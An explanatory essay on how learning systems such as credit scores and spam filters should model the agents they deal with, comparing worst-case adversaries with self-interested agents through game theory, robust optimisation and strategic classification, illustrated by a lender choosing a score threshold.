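# Worst-case adversaries or self-interested agents: how learning systems should model those they deal with

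## Learners, other agents and the games between them

A learner is a system that fits a model or chooses a rule from data, such as a spam filter, an admissions formula or a credit score. Machine learning normally relies on new cases following the same statistical pattern as the training examples. That breaks down when the data come from agents (people, firms or programs) who care about the result and can act to influence it. For example, spammers reword their messages and students retake tests. If the agents are learning too, the right answer changes as they change their behaviour, which Vidal calls a moving target in *Learning in Multiagent Systems*.

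The designer of a learner has to assume something about how the agents will behave, and two assumptions dominate the research. Under the worst-case assumption, agents do whatever harms the learner most, within stated limits on what they can do. Under the self-interest assumption, each agent does whatever best serves its own goals, which may hurt the learner, help it or not affect it. Both assumptions come from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The example of a lender that scores loan applicants is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

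### A lender and its applicants

A lender wants to approve the applicants who will repay and reject the rest, but it can't tell in advance who will repay. It combines features it can see, such as income and the number of open credit accounts, into a score and approves everyone whose score reaches a cut-off. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) uses nearly the same setup, in which each applicant has a visible score and a hidden state, qualified or unqualified, and the firm announces its rule before anyone applies.

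Applicants who know how a credit score works can change what goes into it. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) gives the example of people who take out extra credit cards, which raises their scores without making them more creditworthy. Researchers call this gaming, and they use "improvement" for changes that make the applicant a safer borrower.

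*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) identifies exact knowledge of the rule as a key assumption throughout this literature, but Podimata grants that people seldom have it. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) observe in *Strategic Classification* that fear of gaming is a common reason for keeping scores secret. But secrets leak, outsiders can work out a good deal from who gets accepted, and in some applications regulators require disclosure. Assuming that applicants can fully see the score is therefore a simplification, though a cautious one for the lender to plan around.

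### Utility, best response and equilibrium

Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for an agent. For an applicant, Podimata writes it as a difference:

utility = value of the lender's decision − cost of changing one's features

The cost covers fees, time and trouble. An agent's best response is the action that gives it the highest utility, given what the others do. If an applicant cares only about approval and leaving the file alone costs nothing, the best response for someone who already passes is to change nothing. Someone who fails looks for the lowest-cost change that would pass, and makes it only if it costs less than approval is worth to them.

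In a zero-sum game the two players' payoffs always add up to zero, so that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Games without this restriction are general-sum. Lending is general-sum:

| What happens | Lender | Applicant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approves someone who will repay | Gains | Gains |
| Approves someone who will default | Loses money | Gains |
| Rejects someone who would have repaid | Loses a customer | Loses the loan |
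| Rejects someone who would have defaulted | Avoids a loss | Loses the loan |

Lender and applicant are opponents only where the applicant would default. With a good borrower they want the same decision.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Vidal gives a small game in which each of two players picks A or B. The first player gets 8 or 9 from A, depending on the other's choice, and only 1 or 3 from B, so A is better whatever the second player does. The second player expects A and picks B, which gives 4 rather than 2. These choices are the equilibrium, with payoffs of 9 and 4. Each player also gets their highest possible payoff in the game, which can't happen in a zero-sum game unless every outcome has the same payoffs.

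Every game with finitely many players and actions has a Nash equilibrium if the players may randomise. A game may have several equilibria, with nothing to determine which one the players will reach. Players may also do better by leaving an equilibrium together.

Nash equilibrium is also poorly suited to the lender's situation, because the lender moves first. In a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game, the leader publicly commits to a strategy and the follower best-responds to it. Here the lender announces a rule without having seen the applicants' original features. Each applicant studies the rule and decides what to present, and the lender then applies the rule to what it receives. A good rule for the lender works well on the applications that the rule itself will bring in.

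The lender benefits from committing to a rule first. It could always announce the rule it would have used in a Nash equilibrium, so (ties aside) it does at least as well, and often it can do better. But it has to stick to the rule it announces. Suppose it sets a cut-off high enough that people who would default find it not worth padding their files to reach. The applicants just below the cut-off then turn out to be sound borrowers who didn't bother to pad their files, and the lender would profit by approving them. If applicants expect it to do that, the lower cut-off becomes the real one, and the people the lender meant to deter will pad their files to reach it.

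Mechanism design goes further by letting a designer (economists also say principal) choose the rules of the game so that self-interested play leads to a result the designer wants. A mechanism is incentive compatible if reporting truthfully is in everyone's own interest. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) illustrates the difficulty with an example. Erika owns a piano that Peter might buy, and neither knows what it is worth to the other. Both name a price, and if Peter's is higher they trade halfway between. If both named honest prices, every worthwhile sale would happen, but Erika gains by asking for more than her true value and Peter by offering less than his. If each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, then in the best equilibrium they trade only when Peter's value exceeds Erika's by at least 1/4. Sales then happen in 9/32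 of all cases, when they should happen in half. The lost sales are the least valuable ones, so about 84% of the possible gain survives. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism with voluntary participation does better in this setting.

### What the choice of assumption changes

*Adversaries With Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) distinguishes the two assumptions by which errors benefit the opponent. A worst-case adversary gains from any error, whereas a self-interested agent gains only from some. *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (Chen, Liu and Podimata, 2019) gives the examples of a student who improves a test score and a spammer who rewords an email. Neither wants the classifier to fail for its own sake.

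A lender that prepares for the worst case picks the rule that loses least after the most damaging change anyone could make to each file. The possible changes include some that push good borrowers below the cut-off, which no applicant would make. A lender that assumes applicants are self-interested can ignore such changes and pick the rule that loses least after each applicant's best response.

When applicants respond to a lender's rule, this also changes how to measure the performance of a lender that keeps learning. External regret is the gap between the lender's total payoff and what the best single rule would have earned on the applications it received. Strategic regret, which Chen and colleagues call Stackelberg regret, is the gap between the lender's total payoff and what the best single rule would have earned if applicants had responded to that rule. An application padded to clear one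 cut-off is poor evidence of what the same person would have submitted under another, and a lender can do well by one measure while doing badly by the other.

The choice of model also affects which data a learning system should trust. Against a worst-case adversary, any entry that could have been tampered with is suspect, and the change could be in any direction. If the system is instead screening self-interested applicants against a cut-off, it has much less to suspect, because no applicant has reason to spend effort on looking worse or on scoring higher than the cut-off requires. Applications far above the cut-off are therefore probably genuine, and inflated scores will cluster just above it.

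Precautions against manipulation often burden honest people. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives an example in which everyone at 50 or above on some scale is qualified, so a cut-off of 50 would be perfect if nobody could alter their features. Once people can alter them, some who are recognisably qualified have to make extra effort to be accepted. A lender that prepares for the worst case may also guard against changes that nobody makes. This usually leads to more mistakes on ordinary applications, which harm the good borrowers it wrongly rejects as well as the lender itself. Assuming self-interest carries a different risk, because a lender that misjudges what applicants want is left open to manipulation it did not prepare for.

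Vorobeychik, in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), argues that research on worst-case adversaries and research on self-interested agents share essentially the same mathematics, and that the usual distinctions between them are often superficial. On this view, attackers who maximise error were only ever a stand-in for real attackers, and engineers can train a defence against any behaviour they can simulate, including self-interested behaviour. This seems right for loan applicants who would default, since a saboteur and a bad risk both want the lender to approve the loan and will make much the same move to get it. The models differ for good borrowers, whom a saboteur would try to get rejected. They also differ over whether the designer can do anything about motives, and Vorobeychik agrees that questions such as incentive compatibility belong to the self-interested case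 and make little sense against a pure adversary.

### Where the two assumptions come from

The worst-case tradition begins with zero-sum games. In 1928 John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which applies to two-player zero-sum games with finitely many actions in which the players may randomise. In these games, the highest expected payoff that one player can guarantee equals the lowest to which the other can limit that player. A player with an optimal randomised strategy therefore neither gains nor loses by announcing it. Committing first, which matters so much to the lender, is an advantage only in general-sum games.

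*Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), by the statistician Abraham Wald, recast statistics as a game between an experimenter and "Nature". The experimenter chooses a procedure for drawing conclusions from data, and Nature chooses the true distribution behind the data. Nature wins the experimenter's risk, which is the expected loss, including the cost of the experiment. Wald saw that the analogy is imperfect, since "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the risk. But because Nature's choice is unknown, he thought it perhaps not unreasonable to behave as if Nature did. In statistics, then, the worst-case adversary was from the start a way of coping with ignorance, and using it didn't require believing in a hostile opponent.

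Economists approached the problem by starting from the agents' motives. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, mechanism design originated with Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1960 defined a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a fixed rule assigns an outcome to every combination of messages. Hurwicz added incentive compatibility in 1972. A year later Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the revelation principle, which Myerson and others generalised. The principle lets a designer looking for the best mechanism consider only those that ask people directly for their private information and make it in their interest to answer honestly.

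Machine learning researchers encountered the problem in spam filtering. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary with its own goals and a budget. In one experiment the spammer gains 20 for each spam message that gets through and loses 1 for each word added as camouflage, so padding a message with more than 20 words is never worthwhile. The filter's worst mistake, blocking a legitimate email, gains the spammer nothing, which makes the game general-sum, although Hardt and colleagues later listed the paper among zero-sum work. In a collection with 481 spam messages, a standard filter missed 94 before the spammer adapted and all 481 afterwards. A filter that anticipated the padding missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When both sides kept adapting, they never reached an equilibrium. Words that worked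 as camouflage became signs of spam, spammers dropped them, and the words then became good camouflage again.

In the single-round experiment, the filter moves last, against a spammer who assumes it is unaware of the game. A lender with a public scoring rule cannot move last, because borrowers can respond to the rule. Hardt and colleagues modelled this order as a Stackelberg game in which a "Jury" publishes a classifier and a "Contestant" responds to it at a cost. In their opening example, a school notices that pupils from homes with many books do well and starts to count books at admission, so parents can buy books that no one reads. They found zero-sum models a poor fit because there are almost always cases in which both sides should do well, such as a good student getting into a good college. Finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method exists for the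 general problem unless P = NP, but they gave efficient algorithms for a natural class of costs that includes the price of books.

Their formulation is still the common one. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) uses it and treats strategic classification as a case of performative prediction, the study of predictions that change the data they are about.

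## What it means to assume the worst

A lender that prepares for the worst case first has to decide which cases to count. The general problem is to

choose x to minimise max { ℓ(x, u) : u in U }

Here x is the learner's decision, such as a cut-off or the weights of a model, and u is whatever the learner doesn't control. The loss ℓ(x, u) depends on both. The uncertainty set U contains every value of u that the decision must withstand. For each candidate x, the learner finds the u in U that makes the loss largest, then picks the x whose largest loss is smallest. The worst u is found separately for each x, so the imagined opponent knows the decision and responds to it, much as applicants respond to a published score.

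This minimax formula guarantees that the learner's loss won't exceed the minimised maximum if the truth lies in U, but it guarantees nothing if the truth lies outside U. It doesn't account for how likely each member of U is or why anyone would bring it about. A learner who knows that some possibility is far-fetched can therefore use that knowledge only by leaving the possibility out of U.

### What goes into the uncertainty set

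Worst-case methods developed as alternatives to stochastic programming, in which the planner knows the probability distribution of the unknown quantities and minimises the expected loss. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give two reasons for them. Planners seldom know the distribution, and a plan tuned to a slightly wrong one can do badly. Expected losses are also very hard to compute when there are many unknowns. In 1973 Soyster proposed dropping the probabilities and planning for the worst values in a set, an approach now called robust optimisation. This can be overly conservative, because a remote possibility in the set counts as much as a likely one. Distributionally robust optimisation is a compromise in which the planner minimises the expected loss under the worst probability distribution in a set.

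Suppose a lender's loan book loses 1 million in a normal year and 9 million in a recession, and one in ten past years was a recession. At that rate, the expected loss is 1.8 million. Under robust optimisation, the lender plans for a loss of 9 million. If it thinks the chance of a recession could be as high as 20%, the worst expected loss is 2.6 million. That figure rises to 9 million if the lender allows for any chance up to 100%, and falls to 1.8 million if it trusts the historical rate exactly.

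Adversarial training, the standard way to harden image classifiers against tampering, fits the same formula. Only the contents of U differ:

| Method | One member of U |
| --- | --- |
| Robust optimisation | A set of values for the unknown quantities |
| Distributionally robust optimisation | A probability distribution over those quantities |
| Adversarial training | An altered version of the training examples, each within a fixed distance of the original |

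Kuhn and colleagues show exactly how this relates to adversarial training. Let U contain every distribution that someone could produce by moving each training example no further than the fixed distance. The worst expected loss over U is then the average of the worst losses on the individual examples, which is what adversarial training minimises. In practice, as Vorobeychik describes, training alternates between searching for the most damaging alteration of each example against the current model and updating the model on the altered examples. For neural networks the search is only approximate, so the ceiling is no longer strict, because a better search might find a more damaging alteration.

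The distributions in U can come from partial knowledge or from data. Herbert Scarf, a pioneer of the approach, assumed in 1958 that a seller knows only the mean and variance of demand. But very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so a set built this way always includes some implausible ones. Later researchers instead used all distributions within some distance of the historical record. As records accumulate, the planner can shrink that distance towards zero, and the problem approaches ordinary stochastic programming.

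### What the adversary stands for

Some people who use the minimax formula believe they face a real enemy. Others use the adversary to represent their own ignorance or to prove a guarantee. Evidence that nobody is hostile matters a great deal to the first group and much less to the others.

Spam, malware and intrusion detectors face real adversaries. Even for them, the worst-case assumption should be narrowed, because only the malicious files will change to escape detection, and a malware author can't alter the parts that do the damage. Vorobeychik adds that researchers set the limits on tampering largely by convention. Security and computer vision researchers measure the size of an alteration differently, which he attributes more to research habits than to any analysis of threats. Evidence about attackers' motives also matters, because the threat of attack is no reason to guard against an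 error that no attacker wants. Ehrenberg and colleagues point out that someone who tampers with road signs to disrupt traffic gains more from turning "stop" into "yield" than from turning "no left turn" into "right turn only".

Scarf's seller faces uncertain demand but no adversary, like a newsagent who must order papers before knowing how many people will want one. Confirming that readers mean no harm wouldn't help with the order, because the newsagent still wouldn't know the distribution of demand. A few years of sales records would help. Similarly, if the lender learns that its applicants are not saboteurs, it has ruled out one motive but may still not know what they will do.

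A small game from Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) is the easiest way to see how a proof uses an adversary. Three numbered coins are either two pennies and a dime or two dimes and a penny. A player must guess whether the odd one out is a penny or a dime, and pays 8 for a wrong guess. For a fee of 1, the player may look at one coin first. Without looking, the best a player can guarantee is an expected loss of 4, by tossing a fair coin to choose the guess. A player who always inspects coin 1, and guesses that the odd coin is of the other kind, loses 9 whenever coin 1 is the odd one. Choosing at random which coin to inspect avoids this. The guess is then wrong one time in three, so the expected loss is 1 + 8/3, or 3⅔, however the coins are arranged.

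To show that no method guarantees a smaller loss, Savage averages the loss over the six possible arrangements, giving each equal weight. Every method loses at least 3⅔ on average, so each must lose at least that much in some arrangement. The equal weights are a step in the proof, and Savage doesn't need to believe that the arrangements are equally likely. The guarantee holds even if a friend laid out the coins.

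### Maximin, expected utility and regret

The worst-case rule for payoffs, called maximin, is to choose the action whose lowest payoff is highest. For example, a lender might choose among three policies in an economy that will either grow or go into recession. Payoffs are in millions, and the expected payoffs assume a 20% chance of recession.

| Policy | Growth | Recession | Lowest payoff | Expected payoff | Largest regret |
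| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lend to a few | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Lend to some | 5 | −4 | −4 | 3.2 | 5 |
| Lend to everyone | 9 | −14 | −14 | 4.4 | 15 |

A lender following maximin lends to only a few, because that policy never pays less than 1. If the lender instead maximizes expected utility, measured in money, it lends to everyone and would switch only if the chance of recession rose above 2/7.

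The last column measures regret, the gap between what a policy earns and what the best policy would have earned in the same state of the economy. Lending to a few earns 1 in a growing economy where lending to everyone would have earned 9, so its regret there is 8. Under minimax regret, the lender chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest, which here is lending to some. This regret concerns a single decision, unlike external and strategic regret, which compare totals over many rounds.

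Savage introduced the regret version because he found Wald's original, which uses payoffs, "utterly untenable" for statistics. His example is a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying a new one costs 1. Using it costs 10 if it is defective and gains 1 if it is sound. A free test is right 99.9% of the time. If the ladder is defective, someone who follows the test gets 0.999 × (−1) + 0.001 × (−10) = −1.009 on average. That is slightly worse than −1, so by maximin the owner throws the ladder away even when the test finds it sound. The regret is 2 for discarding a sound ladder and 9 for using a defective one. Following the test reduces the largest expected regret to 0.009, so under the regret version the owner follows it. Savage therefore held that the charge of extreme pessimism was valid against the payoff version but not against his own.

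Minimax regret has its own problems, because it ignores all probabilities and so leaves out what people know about the likely outcome. Savage imagined an even-money bet, offered in the early 1950s, that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Minimax regret recommends tossing a fair coin to decide whether to take the bet, though Savage expected his readers to consider betting against obsolescence a very sound investment.

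Herman Chernoff raised a different objection, that removing an option the lender has already rejected can change the lender's choice among the rest. In the lending table, suppose a regulator bans the policy of lending to everyone, which the lender had rejected. The best available payoff in a growing economy falls from 9 to 5, which cuts the largest regret from lending to a few to 4. Lending to some still has a largest regret of 5, so the lender switches to lending to a few. Savage agreed that a rule with this property can't be said to select the best action. He defended it as a rule of thumb for people whose probability judgements are too vague to act on, and as a compromise for groups whose members disagree. In the preface to the 1972 edition he went further and listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

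### The defence from ambiguity aversion

Economists later found a defence of the payoff version that allows for partial knowledge. It starts from a 1961 thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Urn B also holds 100 red and black balls, in unknown proportions. A person wins $100 for correctly naming the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. Many people don't care which colour they bet on but prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability of drawing red from urn B fits these choices. Preferring urn A for both colours would mean that red and black each have less than an even chance in urn B, but the two chances must add up to 1. This dislike of unknown odds is called ambiguity aversion.

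Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that they published as an article in 1989, explain the choices by giving the person a set C of probability distributions. The person values each action f at

min { expected utility of f under P : P in C }

and picks the action with the highest value. If someone thinks urn B holds between 40 and 60 black balls, a bet on either colour there has a worst-case winning chance of 40%, against 50% in urn A.

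Their theorem derives this rule, called maxmin expected utility, from conditions on preferences. Some are standard, such as being able to rank all actions consistently. Two are specific to the theory:

- Uncertainty aversion: if a person is indifferent between two actions, a random mixture of them is at least as good as either. In urn B, tossing a fair coin to choose the colour gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn holds.
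- Certainty independence: mixing two actions, in equal proportion, with the same sure outcome never reverses the preference between them. Ordinary expected utility theory requires this for mixtures with any third action, which rules out a taste for hedging.

A person's choices satisfy all the conditions exactly when some utility function and some closed, convex set C represent those choices in this way. Gilboa and Schmeidler connect the result to Wald's criterion and explicitly not to Savage's regret.

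The theorem shows that such caution can be coherent, but it doesn't determine how large C should be. The rule is ordinary expected utility if C contains one distribution and maximin if C contains all of them, in which case the ladder problem returns. The problem disappears for an owner who puts the chance of a defect between 1% and 20%. The worst-case value is then −1.2 for using the ladder untested, which is worse than discarding it, and about 0.6 for following the test, so the owner tests the ladder and uses it if it passes. Savage's absurd result thus depends on C including a distribution under which the ladder is certain to be defective.

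Kuhn and colleagues treat maxmin expected utility as a theoretical basis for distributionally robust optimisation. They also cite evidence of ambiguity aversion in financial and insurance markets, and in rhesus macaques choosing between juice rewards. This evidence helps explain why people like robust plans, but it is much weaker evidence that they should.

### The price of robustness

Bertsimas and Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, put a number on what caution costs. They consider plans that must satisfy a constraint, such as a weight limit, whose coefficients are uncertain. Soyster's method protects against every coefficient taking its worst value at once. Bertsimas and Sim instead let the planner set a budget, Γ, on how many coefficients go wrong together. The constraint becomes

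planned total + the Γ largest possible overruns ≤ limit

The planner ignores uncertainty when Γ = 0 and uses Soyster's method when Γ = n, the number of uncertain coefficients. The plan is certain to satisfy the constraint if no more than Γ coefficients change. If more change, the plan will probably still satisfy it, because overruns in some coefficients tend to offset savings in others. When the errors are independent and symmetric around zero, the probability of breaking the constraint is at most exp(−Γ²/2n).

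The budget needed for a given level of safety therefore grows only with the square root of n. To keep this bound at 1%, a planner with 200 uncertain coefficients needs a budget of about 43, or 21% of them. With 20,000 coefficients, the budget is about 429, or 2%.

Their main illustration is a knapsack problem: choose from 200 items to get the most value without exceeding a weight limit of 4,000, when each item's weight may be off by up to 10%. Ignoring the uncertainty gives a value of 5,592. Full protection gives 5,283, a loss of 5.5%. With a budget of 36.8 the value is 5,506, a loss of 1.54%, and the chance of exceeding the limit is at most 0.57% by a sharper bound that they also prove. (The exponential formula gives 3.4%.)

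The small loss from robustness depends on the errors being independent. An enemy who could choose the weights would make every item heavy at once. Self-interested agents can have a similar effect without hostility, since applicants who face the same scoring rule have reason to inflate the same features. In these cases the solution is still protected against any Γ changes, but the probability bound no longer holds.

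### When worst-case planning is cheap and when it is ruinous

Savage thought the minimax rule most acceptable when its largest possible loss is small compared with what other reasonable actions risk. Easily obtained information often makes this possible. In one example, Peter and Paul must place a joint bet on which side won a large vote. Peter is sure that one side has 55%, and Paul is equally sure that the other does. Without evidence, they can guarantee only that their loss will not exceed 0.5 on Savage's scale. If they agree, without either changing his mind, to follow the majority in a random sample of 1,001 ballots, that limit drops to about 0.0008.

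Worst-case planning is also worthwhile when a loss can't be undone. Giving up 5.5% of a cargo's value is reasonable if overloading would sink the ship, but wasteful if it would only mean leaving a crate on the quay. Engineers designing a bridge or a chemical plant often face the first kind of constraint, where a small violation can destroy the whole structure.

Preparing for the worst case can make performance much worse in other cases, even when U looks reasonable. Savage describes a statistician who sees 100,000 tosses of a biased coin and must estimate its chance of heads, with a penalty equal to the squared error. The obvious estimate is the share of heads observed. The minimax estimate pulls that share slightly towards one half, which makes the expected penalty the same whatever the coin's bias. If the true chance is exactly one half, this cuts the expected penalty by about 0.6%. Once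 the true chance is more than 0.04 away from one half, the obvious estimate is better, and at 0.8 the minimax estimate's expected penalty is about 55% higher. Adversarial training similarly lowers image classifiers' accuracy on images that nobody has altered.

With a large enough U, the safest plan may be to do nothing. A lender that allows for an economy in which every borrower defaults will approve no one. Savage gives the example of a paper napkin manufacturer who must decide how much to spend on quality control without knowing how the public will react to better or worse napkins. If the manufacturer applied the minimax rule to the public's reaction as well as to the napkins, he would leave the business. Savage believed that in practice manufacturers rely on their own probability judgements about the public, and increasingly use minimax methods only for the state of the product.

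## What it means to assume self-interest

A lender that assumes self-interest has a much smaller uncertainty set, containing only each applicant's best response. It can calculate that response if it knows what applicants want and how much money or effort they would need to alter their files.

### Strategic classification

The standard model of this situation goes by the name of strategic classification. The learner publishes a rule f, with f(x) = 1 if it accepts someone with features x and f(x) = 0 if it doesn't. Changing features from x to x′ costs c(x, x′). An agent with true features x then presents the x′ that maximises

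f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Acceptance is worth 1, so nobody spends more than 1 to get it. The right decision, h(x), is 1 if the person would repay and 0 otherwise. The learner's goal is to find the rule f with the smallest chance that f(x′) differs from h(x). The rule uses only the presented features, x′, but the right decision depends on the original ones, x, because the model treats every change as gaming.

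Searching through all possible rules sounds hopeless. Hardt and colleagues showed that the search comes down to choosing a single number if costs are separable, meaning that

c(x, x′) = max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)}

Here c₁ depends only on where the agent starts, and c₂ only on where it ends up. Buying books to impress a school fits this form. Going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of the extra 50, and giving books away is free.

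Under separable costs, the same accepted x′ has the lowest cost for every applicant. Everyone who games a rule can therefore move to that point, and the value of c₂ there determines who is accepted. The learner can replace the rule with a threshold on c₂ without losing accuracy. It tries each threshold that would change the results on its m training examples (at most m + 1 thresholds) and keeps the most accurate.

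This method is efficient even when h is so intricate that no efficient method could learn it from honest data. Gaming erases the intricate detail, since any two applicants with the same c₁ get the same decision. The method is guaranteed only to come close to the best accuracy possible against gaming, which may be low. If good and bad students could afford books equally well, no rule based on books would tell them apart. The method also extends to agents who can choose among k separable ways of changing their features, but its computing time grows exponentially with k.

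All this assumes that the learner knows the costs, which is open to question (see the next section). In tests on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues' algorithm beat a standard classifier even when the assumed costs were only roughly right. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) reproduced their set-up on balanced data, where random guessing is right 50% of the time. An ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from 81% on unaltered examples to about 54% once spammers could respond. Training with the spammers' true costs restored accuracy to about 80% for many of the costs tested.

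### A lender with a cut-off of 600

Suppose applicants with a true credit score of 600 or more will repay and the rest will default. Approval is worth 1 to every applicant, and each point of score costs 0.01 to fake. Nobody will fake more than 100 points, because that would cost more than approval is worth.

The lender should set its threshold at 700. Anyone with a true score of at least 600 can reach 700 at a cost of at most 1, and we assume that an applicant who would just break even goes ahead. Anyone below 600 would have to pay more than 1, so they don't try, and the lender makes no errors. In general, the lender should take the threshold that would be right if nobody gamed it and raise it by the most that anyone would fake.

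Now replace the applicants' own choices with a worst-case adversary who may move anyone's score by up to 100 points in either direction. Against a threshold of 600, the adversary lifts defaulters from the 500s over the line and drags good borrowers from the 600s below it. The lender errs on a band of scores 200 points wide. Changing the threshold moves the band but doesn't shrink it, as this table of the true scores on which the lender errs shows:

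| Threshold | Nobody alters a score | Self-interested applicants | Worst-case adversary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 | None | 500–600 | 500–700 |
| 650 | 600–650 | 550–600 | 550–750 |
| 700 | 600–700 | None | 600–800 |

The band gets wider if the threshold is below 500 or above 700. The lender's best option against this adversary is to put the band where few applicants fall.

At 700, all the errors in the last column are good borrowers whose scores someone has pushed down, which no applicant would do. The first column shows a weakness of assuming self-interest. A threshold of 700 makes no errors only if good borrowers with scores in the 600s fake the missing points. The lender turns them away if they are too honest to do so or don't know the rule, so its accuracy depends heavily on whether applicants best-respond.

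### Who pays for the accuracy

An applicant with a true score of 620 is a good borrower but has to spend 0.80 to reach 700, which leaves 0.20 of the loan's value. With a threshold of 600, the same person would have paid nothing. The spending also produces nothing, because faked points don't make anyone more likely to repay.

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) call this the social burden of a rule. They define it as the average minimum amount that people who deserve acceptance would have to spend to get it. For five good borrowers with scores of 620, 660, 700, 740 and 780, the burden is 0 at a threshold of 600, 0.06 at 650 (where only the first has to pay) and 0.24 at 700.

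Milli and colleagues prove that any rule more accurate against gaming than the naive threshold also imposes a higher burden, provided that looking like a better risk always requires more of applicants the further they go, and looking like a worse one requires nothing. The naive threshold (600 here) and the gaming-proof one (700) are therefore two ends of a range, and anything above the range is worse for both sides. A lender that sets its threshold at 650 accepts defaulters from 550 up, but the burden on the applicant at 620 is 0.30 instead of 0.80. Milli and colleagues argue that earlier research considered only the two ends, and that most institutions should choose something between them.

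The burden also falls unevenly. If each point costs some group 0.02 instead of 0.01, its members will raise their scores by at most 50 points. At a threshold of 700, the group's good borrowers with scores from 600 to 650 no longer get loans, and reaching the threshold from 660 costs a member 0.80, compared with 0.40 for others. Milli and colleagues show that raising accuracy widens such gaps. For an applicant at 620, the gap in cost between the groups is 0.30 when the threshold is 650 and 0.80 when it is 700.

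### When agents want different things

So far every applicant wants approval. Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, drop this assumption by giving each person a number r, the value they put on acceptance. It can be negative. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, people with paid leave tended to want a test, while some on low incomes without leave preferred to avoid one. Each person now presents the x′ that maximises

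r · f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Familiar models differ only in the values of r:

| Value of r | Model |
| --- | --- |
| 0 for everyone | Ordinary classification, with no reason to change anything |
| 1 for everyone | Strategic classification |
| 1 for the unqualified, −1 for the qualified | Worst-case adversary |

If moving a score costs 0.01 a point in both directions, the last row describes exactly the adversary that forced errors across 200 points. Mathematically, a worst-case adversary is a self-interested agent that benefits when the learner is wrong.

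This common framework lets us compare how much data each assumption requires. The usual measure is the VC dimension of a class of rules, which is the size of the largest group of people that the rules can sort into accepted and rejected in every possible way. Thresholds on a single score have VC dimension 1, because no threshold accepts the lower of two scores and rejects the higher. Sundaram and colleagues define the strategic VC dimension by counting the sortings that remain possible after people have responded. If this dimension is d, a number of examples proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε² is enough to come within ε of the best rule in the class, with probability 1 − δ.

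With separable costs, the strategic VC dimension is at most 2 for any rules and any motives. For rules that compare a weighted sum of n features with a threshold, it is at most n + 1, the same as the ordinary VC dimension, provided that a given change costs everyone the same. Learning such rules therefore takes no more data when motives are mixed than when they are hostile. Differences in cost matter more, because the dimension is infinite even with two features if costs can vary freely from person to person.

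Other classes of rules can be unlearnable even when everyone wants the same thing. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) constructs a class whose ordinary VC dimension is 1 but whose strategic version has infinite VC dimension, however short the distance people can move. This can happen, for example, when each rule accepts a few scattered points and no two rules share a point. The ordinary VC dimension is then at most 1, because a higher dimension would require one rule that accepts two people and another that accepts only the first, and those rules would share a point. Once people can move, each rule also accepts everyone near its points, and these neighbourhoods can overlap in every possible pattern.

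Surprisingly, a purely hostile opponent can be easier to calculate against than people who want different things. Sundaram and colleagues found efficient methods for fitting weighted scores only in cases that resemble the adversarial one, where the unqualified want acceptance more than the qualified do. Without restrictions on motives, the problem is NP-hard.

### When agents want the right answer

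Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, study users who want the prediction to be correct, the opposite of adversaries. People who use a search engine or get recommendations from a shop usually want this, as would a loan applicant who doesn't want a loan they can't repay.

If all applicants were like this and knew their own prospects, the lender would make no errors at any threshold from 500 to 700. Good borrowers just below the threshold would raise their scores above it, and risky ones just above would lower theirs below it. The adversary, with the same power to move scores, causes errors across 200 points at each of these thresholds.

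Real users know less than this, so in one of Levanon and Rosenfeld's models each user has only a noisy guess at the right answer, and in another the user judges by a few past experiences. Levanon and Rosenfeld call a task incentive-aligned if some rule makes no more errors after users respond than the best rule makes when nobody responds. This is a weak test because it measures only errors, not what users give up to respond. The task of the lender whose applicants all want approval also passes, because a threshold of 700 makes no errors.

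When users want the right answer, the learner should explain its rule as clearly as possible so that their changes help, whereas openness has mixed effects when everyone wants approval. The learner also has to train differently. Standard methods favour rules that leave a wide margin between the examples and the boundary. Users who make changes to cross the boundary stop as soon as they are over it, so their distance from it no longer indicates how clear-cut their case was. Levanon and Rosenfeld propose a corrected measure of margin, which also works for other motives.

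### Gaming and improvement

Paying off a debt also raises a credit score, but it does so by making the borrower more likely to repay. In the notation above, the right decision after gaming is still h(x), so the learner errs if f(x′) ≠ h(x). After an improvement, the right decision is h(x′), so the learner errs if f(x′) ≠ h(x′).

Suppose applicants earn their extra points instead of faking them, still at 0.01 each. With a threshold of 600, applicants in the 500s improve to 600 and become good borrowers, so the lender gains customers and makes no errors. A threshold of 700 also produces no errors, but applicants in the 500s stay as they are, and good borrowers in the 600s do unnecessary work. The better threshold is therefore 700 if the points are fake and 600 if they are real.

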